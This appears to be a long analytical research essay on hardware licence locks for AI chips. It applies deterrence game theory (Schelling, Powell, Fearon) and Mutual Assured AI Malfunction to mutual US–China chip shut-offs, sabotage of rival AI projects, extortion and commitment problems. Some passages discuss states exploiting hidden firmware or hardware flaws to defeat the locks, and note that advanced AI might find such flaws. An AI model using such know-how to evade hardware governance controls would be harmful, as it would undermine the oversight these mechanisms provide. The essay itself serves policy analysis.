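Exempting the same share of each side's chips can make a shut-off more tempting. If A and B each exempt another 35% of their computing, the shares that can be switched off fall to 5% and 55%. A shut-off by both would then leave A with 95 units and B with 45. A's lead would be only about two to one, but A would lose just 5 units instead of 40. As in Schelling's point about small missile forces, a limit that looks like disarmament can also weaken retaliation.

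#### Filling in real values

No chips now in use need a rival's signed licence to run, so neither the United States nor China can switch off any of the other's computing power by withholding licences. Estimating the share each could switch off under a future arrangement would require knowing each country's total usable computing power, how much of it needed the rival's signature, and how much came from older, smuggled or secretly produced chips that didn't.

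Estimates of how much AI computing power each country has are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), counts chips instead and puts China's share at about 18%, many of them weaker models. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

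The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has computing power equivalent to 4.6 million Nvidia H100s, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it on American-designed chips. If only American-designed chips had locks, Washington could switch off at most that 65%, and the true share would be lower because many of those chips have already been made without locks. Washington also couldn't switch off Chinese-designed chips, such as the Huawei chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or just under 2% of the 4.6 million.

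American data centres use almost no Chinese chips, so China could switch off America's AI chips only if a treaty put both countries' signature checks on all new chips, whoever designed them.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing power in foreign data centres, but a third of what they can use to train the most advanced models. Washington can threaten this access through export law, even without an off switch in the chips. In November 2026 it began requiring export licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. The share of Chinese computing power that Washington can threaten therefore depends on whether one counts all of it or only the part suitable for frontier training, and on whether one includes legal controls as well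 as off switches.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. At the upper end, they would have made up most of China's AI computing power at that time. New chips with a lock like Petrie's would still need American licences after being smuggled, so Washington could disable them by withholding those licences. This would work on all smuggled chips except those without such a lock, including any made before locks were introduced.

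The older chips lose importance quickly if total computing power keeps growing. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) puts that growth at about 3.3 times a year. If all new chips had locks from a given date and the old ones stayed in use, the old ones would make up 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds slower growth, 2.5 times a year, in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. If the total grew at that rate, the old chips' share would be 40% after one year and 16% after two.

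These are world averages, and the two countries would not move at the same pace. Under the Institute for Progress forecast, about half of China's computing power in 2027 would come from chips it already has. By one estimate, the United States added 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, so a larger part of its stock would probably be new. If both countries put locks on every new chip, the United States might soon have the larger share of its computing power exposed to a shutdown by the other, even though it started far ahead.

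A state could secretly keep chips that its rival can't switch off. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips and a recall to fit locks to some of them, but they concede that it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centre exists. A state that can make its own chips could also leave the scheme gradually by producing new ones without locks, although no country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. A rival that expected this would know that its ability to switch off the other's chips was shrinking.

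### When a patch can take the power away

A state might rely on a hidden flaw in its rival's chips instead of an open agreement, but it could lose that access. The rival can repair the flaw if it finds it, and an attack that uses the flaw shows the rival where to look. The state can't reveal its access to make a threat credible without risking its loss, so the access is more useful for a surprise attack than for deterrence. Schelling placed weapons at the dangerous end of his scale if they lose most of their value when their owner waits, because they give the owner a reason to strike early.

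If the victim of a shut-off planned to retaliate through a hidden flaw in the attacker's systems, the attacker could remove that option with a routine security update, perhaps without knowing it. A state with such access would therefore feel pressure to use it before each update that might fix the flaw.

A secret way around the shutoff may not work for long either. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions of the firmware should expire after perhaps a month, so that the approvers can fix flaws quickly. A state that had found a flaw might then have only weeks to exploit it. But in their basic arrangement every approver must sign the fix, including the state using the flaw. That state could refuse to sign and keep using the flaw, unless the others were willing to let all their chips lock down until it signed.

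A flaw in a chip's circuits would last much longer than one in its firmware, since firmware updates cannot change the circuits. Frequent updates therefore remove the advantage of knowing about a firmware flaw, but a state that had found a hardware flaw could wait for years and choose when to use it.

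## When fear of being hit first makes striking first rational

A government that would rather both countries kept their chips running might still switch off its rival's if it thought the rival was about to act first. The rival might have the same fear, and each might also worry that the other would strike out of fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could lead two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted.

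His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he suspects the burglar thinks this. It seems that a temptation too small to make either man shoot could grow with each step of this reasoning.

Schelling first tried to write the steps as an endless series of probabilities, starting with the chance that the other man wants to shoot and the chance that he thinks his opponent wants to. He gave this up because each new term would have been a separate guess. He then built a game in which each player chooses whether to attack. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5, so both prefer peace to a successful attack. But each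 player has a known chance of attacking after deciding not to, through irrationality or by mistake.

If that chance is 20% for both players, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.40, so both hold back. If it is 80%, attacking is worth 0.10 and holding back 0.04, so both attack. Below 50%, mutual fear adds nothing to the original risk, and above 50% an attack is certain. Schelling found no spiral, because if both players can see that a 20% risk doesn't justify an attack, neither has reason to fear a pre-emptive one, or to fear the other's fear of one.

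One unreliable player can still draw both into a war. Suppose one has an 80% chance of attacking by mistake and the other has a 20% chance. The unreliable player would do better if both held back. But the reliable player won't accept an 80% risk of being attacked, so it attacks first. The unreliable player expects this and attacks too. A government with poor control over its own licensing authority might likewise strike first at a rival it trusted, because it knew the rival couldn't trust it.

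### How fear can multiply

Schelling's model produced a spiral only when he stopped making the players choose outright between attack and peace. If two armed men are each more likely to shoot when frightened, each man's nervousness increases the other's, and the danger grows. A warning system can produce the same effect without nervousness. If it is sensitive enough to catch every real attack, it will also register some seagulls as bombers. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will make its system more sensitive, which makes it more likely to launch its own bombers by mistake. Its rival sees the greater danger and does the same.

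Suppose, as a simplified example, that each side has a 2% chance of attacking by mistake when it has nothing to fear, and adds half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees on the other side. As each reacts to the other, the risk rises from 2% to 3%, then to 3.5%, and settles at 4%. If each side's response is 0.9 of a point instead of half a point, the risk settles at 20%. If it is a full point or more, the risk keeps climbing until war is certain. Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of the two sides' responses is less than 1. One calm government can therefore make up for a jumpy one, since responses of 0.5 and 1.5 give a stable product of 0.75.

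Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this model to Schelling's early career as an economist, when he studied how national income and spending push each other up or down. The model assumes that each side reacts to the other's current risk as if it were fixed, without considering how the other will respond. That may be a fair description of officials in a crisis. But as Wilson argues, the idea of stable deterrence did not simply follow from the logic of rational choice.

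A standing order to the licensing authority might be the chip equivalent of a sensitive warning system. In a tense week, a government might tell the authority to stop signing licences if the other side's were a day late, or let it stop without asking a minister. This would speed up retaliation but also make a mistaken shut-off more likely. Schelling found that both sides could gain by agreeing to make their warning systems less sensitive. He also saw that such an agreement would be hard to check, because it would partly concern how long officials would wait for better evidence in an emergency. An agreement on standing orders would be hard to check for the same reason.

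### A game for two states

Schelling's first game can be adapted to two states that can each switch off the other's chips. "Striking" means refusing to renew the rival's licences, and "waiting" means continuing to renew them. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, with continued peace set at 1.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 1 | B |
| **State strikes** | A | C |

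The first-strike advantage is A − B. Let p be the chance, as the state sees it, that the rival strikes now. The two choices are then worth

waiting: (1 − p) × 1 + p × B

striking: (1 − p) × A + p × C

Waiting is better as long as

(1 − p)(1 − A) > p(C − B).

The left side is the expected cost of striking a rival who would have kept the peace. The right side is the expected cost of waiting for one who strikes. If A is below 1 and C is above B, solving for p gives the threshold below which the state should wait:

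p < (1 − A) / ((1 − A) + (C − B)).

With the values from Schelling's game, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, as he found.

The values in the next table are only illustrative. Retaliation might be doubtful because the attacker had secretly unlocked its own chips, for example.

| | A | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation assured | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.57 ≈ 0.96 |
| Retaliation doubtful | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |

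When retaliation is assured, both states lose most of their computing no matter who strikes first. A state does better by striking only if it is about 96% sure that its rival is striking. When retaliation is doubtful, a one-in-four chance that the rival is striking is enough. At 30%, for instance, waiting is worth 0.73 and striking is worth 0.75.

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) made a similar comparison for American and Soviet nuclear forces in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*. They considered first-strike stability a more demanding test than deterrence, and the case of doubtful retaliation shows why. In that case, deterrence works in quiet times because even a successful strike is worth less than peace, but it fails once either government puts the risk of being struck above 25%.

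Whether striking first is rational depends on how destructive the conflict would be, as well as on the size of the first-strike advantage. Suppose that advantage is 0.1 in both a catastrophic conflict and a mild one. In the catastrophic conflict, A, B and C might be 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, which gives a threshold of 94%. In the mild one, they might be 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90, which gives a threshold of 50%. A state that strikes a peaceful rival by mistake loses 0.85 in the catastrophic conflict but only 0.05 in the mild one, so in the mild one it can act on weaker suspicions. A licence refusal kills nobody directly, and the authority can reverse it, so a shut-off is less terrible than a nuclear strike but easier to justify on weak evidence.

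If A is above 1 and C is above B, striking is best whatever the rival does. With A = 1.2, B = 0.1 and C = 0.4, a state that strikes gets 1.2 instead of 1 if the rival waits, and 0.4 instead of 0.1 if the rival strikes. When both states have these values, they both strike and get 0.4, although both would get 1 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance about the rival's intentions doesn't help, because each state does better by striking even if it is certain the rival will wait. A government might value a shut-off above peace if, for example, it expected the shut-off to help it win an AI race.

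### What strategic uncertainty adds

The formula gives a government's best choice for a given p, but it doesn't determine p. When A is below 1 and C is above B, each state does best to wait if it expects the other to wait, and to strike if it expects the other to strike. If each knows exactly what the other stands to gain and lose, they can settle on waiting, even with a threshold as low as 25%.

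In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) examine what happens when the two sides know this only approximately. In their model, two armed groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and the first attack starts a conflict that ends the game. Chassang and Padro i Miquel distinguish two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, which is A − 1 in the notation used here. The pre-emptive motive is the gain from attacking an opponent who is attacking anyway, which is C − B.

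When both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last as long as A is no higher than 1. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then give each group its own, slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. Now, if the groups are equally strong, peace can last only if

1 − A > C − B,

which is the same as saying that the threshold in the two-state game must be above one half. This remains true even when the estimates are almost perfect.

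To see where the half comes from, suppose each government waits if its estimate of the value of peace is above some cutoff and strikes if it is below. A government whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff thinks its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees a roughly 50% chance of being struck. If it will accept at most a 25% chance, it won't wait. It has to raise its cutoff, and its rival, expecting this, has to raise its own. This continues until neither is willing to wait. The result is close to the spiral Schelling was looking for in 1958, and it doesn't require nervous players or faulty warning systems.

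Peace passes the test when retaliation is assured, because 0.55 is greater than 0.02, but fails when retaliation is doubtful, because 0.10 is less than 0.30. In the doubtful case, both governments would strike even though each preferred peace to a successful strike and was nearly certain that the other did too. With AI chips, each government would probably be less sure of the other's preferences than in the model, because a government's estimate of what peace is worth would depend on matters it keeps secret, such as how close its laboratories are to a breakthrough.

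In this model, weapons don't always deter. More destructive weapons make a surprise attack less rewarding, but they also make it worse to be the victim of one, which strengthens the motive to pre-empt. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that very destructive weapons such as nuclear bombs will typically deter, whereas weapons of intermediate power may make peace less stable. Chip shut-offs seem more likely to be intermediate, at least if the victim's economy and armed forces can keep going without the chips.

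Unequal strength can help keep the peace in this model. When the two states differ, peace requires that each state's A be below 1 and that the product of their 1 − A values exceed the product of their C − B values. If both have the values for doubtful retaliation, these products are 0.01 and 0.09, and peace fails. If one state instead has little to fear from a shut-off, so that its C − B is only 0.02, the second product falls to 0.006 and peace can last. But a stronger state probably also has more to gain from attacking. If its A rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the first product falls to 0.005 and peace fails again.

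At first, Washington could probably stop many Chinese chips and Beijing almost no American ones. Washington would have no reason to fear a Chinese shut-off, and Beijing would gain little by attempting one. Neither would have much reason to strike pre-emptively, but the threat of a Chinese shut-off would not deter an American government that wanted to strike for advantage rather than out of fear.

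### Mistrust and failed deterrence

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses two standard games to contrast conflicts caused by fear with conflicts that start because one side is not afraid enough. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both cooperate, and a hunter who doubts his partner goes after a hare instead. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve.

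The two-state game is a stag hunt when A is below 1 and C is above B. It becomes chicken when A is above 1 and B is above C, so that a state would rather strike a passive rival than leave it alone, but would rather be the only one struck than have both states strike. In chicken, fear of being struck discourages striking instead of encouraging it. With A = 1.2, B = 0.6 and C = 0.2, a state does better by striking only if it puts the chance of a rival strike below one-third.

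A public rehearsal of a shut-off might restrain a rival in a game of chicken, but it could frighten the rival into acting first in a stag hunt, where mistrust drives the conflict. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in an earlier draft, recall their previous findings that talks between the two sides may restore confidence in a stag hunt, while hawkish outsiders can set off a spiral of fear with alarming messages. They also found that hawkish outsiders can't do this in a game of chicken, but dovish ones can sometimes persuade one side to back down.

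A standoff over chips could be either a game of chicken or a stag hunt. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a high cost of conflict leads to chicken, and a low cost combined with a large first-mover advantage leads to a stag hunt. But the result for high costs assumes that a state facing a challenge can still avoid conflict by conceding. They note that if states instead feared surprise attacks that started a conflict automatically, mistrust could drive even a very costly one. An announced refusal to renew 90-day licences resembles the challenge in their model, because the other side has weeks to concede, but a refusal to renew two-day licences is much closer to a surprise attack.

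### Backing down before the licences run out

Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, argues that strategists focus too much on the first-strike advantage. He describes a set of games in which striking first is advantageous if there is going to be a war, yet the crisis is completely stable. States in a crisis can back down as well as wait or strike.

Adding the option to concede to the two-state game can change the outcome. Suppose retaliation is doubtful and a government sees a 50% chance of being struck. Waiting is then worth 0.55 to it and striking 0.65. If conceding the dispute would end the crisis and is worth 0.70, the government concedes. A rival that understands this has less reason to fear a strike, and so less reason to launch one itself. Neither government strikes, even though the first-strike advantage is still 0.80.

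In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter from his book on nuclear deterrence, Powell (1990) considers crises among more than two nuclear powers. With M powers, the crisis is completely stable if a state needs to be more than (M − 1)/M sure of war before it will strike. That is 67% for three powers and 80% for five. If something similar holds for chips, an agreement among five states that could each stop the others' chips would need a higher threshold than an agreement between two. The 96% threshold for assured retaliation would be high enough for either.

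The danger of a first strike may also discourage states from starting a crisis. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, finds that conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. For the same reason, a government might be more careful with its navy if it thought a clash at sea could lead the two countries to shut off each other's AI chips. Crises would then be less frequent, though each would be more dangerous.

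How far Powell's objection applies to chips depends on whether a state can still back down as its licences near expiry. A state that backs down in a nuclear crisis is safe if its rival does nothing, but a state that depends on licences needs its rival to accept the concession and issue new ones before its chips stop. Licences lasting 90 days leave time for this, while two-day licences would require the governments to settle almost overnight. A late settlement would still turn the chips back on, whereas no settlement can restore a bombed city. But a state that feared losing an AI race might not accept even a temporary stop.

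Silence also becomes more alarming as the deadline approaches. Suppose a government starts with a 10% suspicion that its rival means to refuse, and a rival who meant to renew would have a 50% chance of having signed by now. If no signature has arrived, the suspicion should rise to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50), or 18%. If the chance of having signed by now were 90%, the suspicion should be 53%. The suspicion passes the 25% threshold for doubtful retaliation when the chance of having signed reaches two-thirds. With assured retaliation, the government can keep waiting until that chance reaches 99.6%, which in practice means almost until the deadline.

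Schelling observed that governments are especially reluctant to back down if doing so makes them vulnerable even for a moment. Offline licences create such moments because an authority can't recall them once chips have loaded them. If both governments have stopped signing licences and one resumes as a gesture of peace, it gives up its means of retaliation until the new licences expire.

The renewal calendar could cause the same problem even without a crisis. Suppose that all Chinese chips need new licences from Washington on the 1st of each month, and all American chips need them from Beijing on the 16th. Once Beijing has renewed the American licences, Washington can refuse to renew the Chinese ones on the 1st. Chinese chips would stop that day, while American chips would run for another fifteen days whatever Beijing did. Beijing can foresee this on the 16th and could refuse first, gaining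 a similar head start. Each government would therefore have a reason to strike on its own signing day, before the other's. If all the licences expired on the same day and the two governments exchanged renewals simultaneously, neither would get this head start.

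## Using the threat to bargain or to stop a rival pulling ahead

Even a government that does not fear being struck first could threaten to switch off its rival's chips to win concessions, or switch them off because the rival is pulling ahead.

Aarne and Petrie make the most direct proposal for using chips in this way. Under their proposal, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding operating licences. They don't expect anyone to use this veto regularly. It would mainly give lagging states some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

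They also mention a narrower veto, covering only training runs that push the frontier and much larger deployments of existing models. It would threaten less of a country's economy, but they consider it harder to implement, presumably because a chip would have to detect such a run, whereas a plain licence only has to expire.

The leading state has little reason to volunteer for either. Aarne and Petrie expect it to prefer what they call a sovereignty guarantee, such as a promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. It could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. The trailing state would take a risk by accepting this, because it might be too weak to bargain by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. Aarne and Petrie therefore think it may push for a stronger guarantee early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

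### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

Aarne and Petrie compare their veto to a less explosive form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* uses that term for its claim that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. In it, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger other states whether or not its makers controlled it. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. They might start by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it if all else failed. A huge data centre is hard to bury or defend, so a state should expect sabotage and have less reason to start such a project.

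Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this describes the present situation, with or without a treaty. They mention a "joint off-switch" as one thing that could make the situation more stable, but don't explain how the switch would work.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before the rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In their view, critics who ask whether a victim could retaliate, as Wildeford and Delaney do in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), apply the wrong test. But pre-emption needs better intelligence than retaliation does, because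 a state has to judge how close its rival is to a breakthrough instead of responding to an attack it knows has happened.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could judge a rival's progress well. He argues that chips, data centres and computing power are poor guides because a new algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less hardware than its American rivals. Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts and to be spread across many laboratories. In his view, Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and sabotage the effort as a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a real bid.

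*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) is more confident. It says China would be unlikely to miss an American project nearing superintelligence, given the evidence available from energy use, supply chains, researchers' activities and human spies. These signs would probably reveal a very large project, but they would be less useful for judging whether it was a month or two years from success, which a government would need to know before acting.

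Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also suggest a threshold for sabotage, which is the point when a rival's AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. That is clearer than "superintelligence", but an outsider might find it hard to tell full autonomy from heavy use of AI under human direction.

### What licences would change

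Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Licences would remove this difficulty, because a country could refuse them to every governed chip with almost no effort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, because it would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. Refusing licences would give states a non-violent alternative that better network security couldn't block.

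However, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that an attacker with little to lose has little reason not to try, even if the attack will probably fail. Retaliation is almost the only harm a state would suffer from refusing licences.

Licences may also take too long to expire. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by David Abecassis that AI systems doing their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They answer that most projections are for months to years. If licences lasted 90 days, most chips would keep running for weeks after a country refused to renew them. That could still disrupt a project that needed a year, but might be too late for one that needed three weeks. Two-day licences would expire soon enough for both.

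A false alarm would do less harm than one that led to a missile strike, because a state can reverse a refusal to issue licences. In Arnold's example of the misread cloud-computing service, Washington could issue new licences once it understood its mistake, and China would have lost computing time but no data centres.

A general refusal of licences would stop the chips that run ordinary AI services as well as those used for a state's AI project. The state could keep those services by halting the project, so it would have a reason to give in. This answers another objection to MAIM. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state gains little by giving in, because halting its project would leave it about as badly off as having a rival sabotage it. However, a general refusal would also give the state more reason to see the move as an attack on its whole economy.

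The victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to blame, or even that anyone interfered. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works anyway, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who is responsible. But a government that wants to bargain over its signature has to make clear that it is the one withholding it. The victim of a licence refusal knows which authority didn't sign, so it knows whom to negotiate with and whom to punish.

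Unlike sabotage, the arrangement would also require both sides to agree beforehand. A treaty could specify which projects justify a refusal and how much warning a state must give. A state could still break these terms, but they would make it easier to tell a permitted refusal from an attack. Because both sides must agree, a state that is ahead can prevent the arrangement by staying out.

### Acting while the switch still works

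A state that is falling behind may shut off its rival's chips even if the rival has made no threat. Suppose that two states share benefits worth 100 a year for five years. At present each can shut off the other's chips, so they split the benefits equally. From next year the leading state's chips will no longer need licences from the lagging state, which will then have to accept 10 a year. A shut-off now would preserve the equal split but reduce each side's share by 5 a year, to 45.

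| | Laggard's five-year total | Leader's five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split every year | 250 | 250 |
| Shut-off now | 225 | 225 |
| Leader gives up everything this year, then takes 90 a year | 140 | 360 |

Suppose the two states have 100 units of benefit to divide each year. Both prefer an equal split to a shut-off, and the leader can promise one. But next year the leader will be able to take 90, and the laggard will be unable to stop it. Even if the leader gave the laggard all 100 this year, the laggard would do better by switching off the leader's chips now.

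In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon identified this kind of commitment problem as one of the main reasons rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. The problem can arise even when each government knows exactly what the other wants and can do, because the laggard has no reason to rely on a promise that the leader will later gain by breaking.

*Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons why such a promise would be especially weak if powerful AI were at stake. First, a penalty that would deter the United States today, such as damage to its reputation, might seem trivial if it gained overwhelming superiority. Second, even if the present leaders were sincere, their successors might not be, or the leaders themselves might become more aggressive once dominance was within reach.

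Uncertainty makes the problem less severe. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a rival might doubt that AI could give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States was about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. In the five-year example, suppose the laggard gets 250 if all goes well, but only 90 if the leader takes over after an equal first year. It should then wait if it thinks the chance of a takeover is below about 16%. If it gave each of the three conditions even odds, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance would be 12.5%, and it would wait. If a shut-off reduced each side's payoff by 20 a year instead of 5, the laggard would wait at any chance up to about 63%.

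Licences could solve the commitment problem if they kept working. If every new chip in the leader's country needed the laggard's signature, the laggard wouldn't have to trust the leader's promise, because it could still stop the chips next year. But if the switch were losing its effect, the laggard would have a reason to use it before it stopped working. That could happen if the leader got new chips without locks or found a flaw that let it unlock its existing ones. The most advanced AI might also be the best tool for finding such a flaw, so the laggard could lose its veto just when it needed it most.

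#### Why the leader may act early too

The leading country's switch may be losing its effect. If Washington could disable American-designed chips in China, for example, each new Chinese-designed chip would reduce the share of Chinese computing that it could stop. Washington would then have a reason to act before China became self-sufficient in chips, even if America was still well ahead.

Mueller notes that a preventive attack could also appeal to a state that has already developed artificial general intelligence and wants to keep its advantage. A shut-off would suit that purpose because it would slow the rival's research while the leader's continued. A leader that knows about the laggard's deadline may also expect the laggard to strike before then and decide to strike first, out of fear as well as a desire to keep its lead.

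None of this shows that either government thinks this way today. Mueller suggests China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach artificial general intelligence first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. In that case, switching off American chips would interrupt research that China hoped to exploit. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. He also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps. If he is right, the country that was behind would have no obvious last chance to act, though it might still gradually lose its leverage.

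### When breaking an agreement pays

In Aarne and Petrie's stability model, where keeping an agreement is worth 1, secretly breaking it doesn't pay as long as

W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

Here W is the value of winning the race relative to cooperation, p is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe (U(W), P(doom) and P(W|D) in the original notation). If W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, q has to stay below 0.74.

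They chose 1.5 for W as a compromise. A state that valued land and resources in proportion to their amount might put W between 2 and 10, while a state mostly content with its position would put it near 1. They reached the 10% by adjusting the result of a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They assume that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind.

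They also say in their appendix that the agreement is stable for every value of q if p is greater than 1/W, but this is a slip. In the worst case, q = 1, the first side to cheat is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe. The condition for stability is then W × (1 − p) < 1, which gives p > 1 − 1/W.

| Value of winning (W) | Printed limit on p (1/W) | Correct limit on p (1 − 1/W) |
|---|---|---|
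| 1.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |

The printed limit is too strict when W is below 2 and too lenient when W is above 2. For example, the agreement counts as stable under that limit when W = 4 and p = 30%. But even if cheating brought no head start (q = 0.5), it would be worth 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, and both states would be tempted to cheat. The error doesn't affect the 0.74 figure.

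Aarne and Petrie use the same model to say that joining an agreement could make sense even for a state with an 80% chance of winning the race. But on their own example values, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that state, compared with 1 for the agreement. For joining to make sense, the state would have to put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or get concessions that made the agreement worth more to it.

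#### If the cheat can also switch off its rival

In the model, a state cheats in secret while its rival keeps computing. If it could also switch off the rival's chips, q, its chance of winning, would approach 1, and p, the risk of catastrophe, might fall. A racing state may take risks because its competitor is close behind, and it can be more careful once that competitor is switched off. Suppose W = 1.5 and a race would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worth at most 0.9, and the agreement holds. If a shut-off made victory certain and cut the risk to 10%, cheating would be worth 1.35, and the shared danger would no longer be enough to hold the agreement together.

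Retaliation can restore the balance. Let r be the probability that the victim succeeds in stopping the attacker's chips in return, and suppose that both states then value their position at 0.5. The shut-off is worth

0.5r + 1.35(1 − r),

which is less than 1 when r is above about 41%. On these illustrative values, the victim's reply doesn't have to be certain, but it can't be a long shot.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. A Lowy Institute commentary argues instead that states will race even when the risk of catastrophe is high, because only the winner gets the prize and states consider certain defeat worse than that risk. The two views partly address different situations. A state that expects its rival to keep an agreement compares racing with peace. If it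 expects the rival to race anyway, it compares racing with defeat, and may race at a level of risk it would otherwise refuse.

### Restraint or repeated extortion

The case for a veto is that advanced AI could endanger every country, so no country should develop it without the others' consent. Aarne and Petrie think a veto could work if it covered research chips but not those running critical services. They add that the power to hold up the system might help some states win safer development or a fairer share of the benefits. Writing about treaties in general, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals are unlikely to agree to halt AI development unless they can detect violations and stop them.

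One objection is that a state could demand concessions each time licences come up for renewal. Aarne and Petrie themselves warn that if all chips lock down when negotiations fail, the states whose signatures are needed could extract excessive concessions. The demands needn't concern AI, and a government might withhold licences over tariffs or Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) already predicts that an AI race will make war over Taiwan more likely.

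How much a state could extort depends on which side would lose more from a stoppage. Suppose that if both refused to sign licences for a month, the leader would lose 60 billion dollars and the laggard 20 billion. Each would pay up to the amount of its loss to avoid this. If they share the benefit of avoiding the stoppage equally, the leader pays the laggard 20 billion. If both would lose the same amount, neither pays anything. A mutual veto therefore encourages extortion mainly when their losses are unequal. Today the losses would be very unequal, but in Washington's favour. The laggard would get the leverage that Aarne and Petrie intend only if the leader's chips really needed the laggard's licences.

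A threat to stop all the chips is also hard to believe in a small dispute, since the laggard would lose 20 billion dollars by carrying it out. Because licences name individual chips, the laggard could instead threaten not to renew the licences of 1% of them. That would cost the leader about 0.6 billion dollars a month, and the laggard about 0.2 billion if the leader replied in proportion. Schelling recommended dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first makes the rest more credible. The United States and China bargained in a similar way in 2025, by restricting each other's supplies of chip-design software and rare earths respectively.

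Large demands would meet a different obstacle, the target's nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence would give a state limited leverage over a nuclear power, because the target can answer a threat to something vital by raising the risk of nuclear war. The same should apply to a threat to switch off chips. Washington might pay to keep its data centres running, but it is unlikely to hand over its most advanced AI if it believes that this would put its survival in China's hands. Sharing technology would also strengthen the state that demands it far more than money or trade would, and so could let it demand more at the next renewal.

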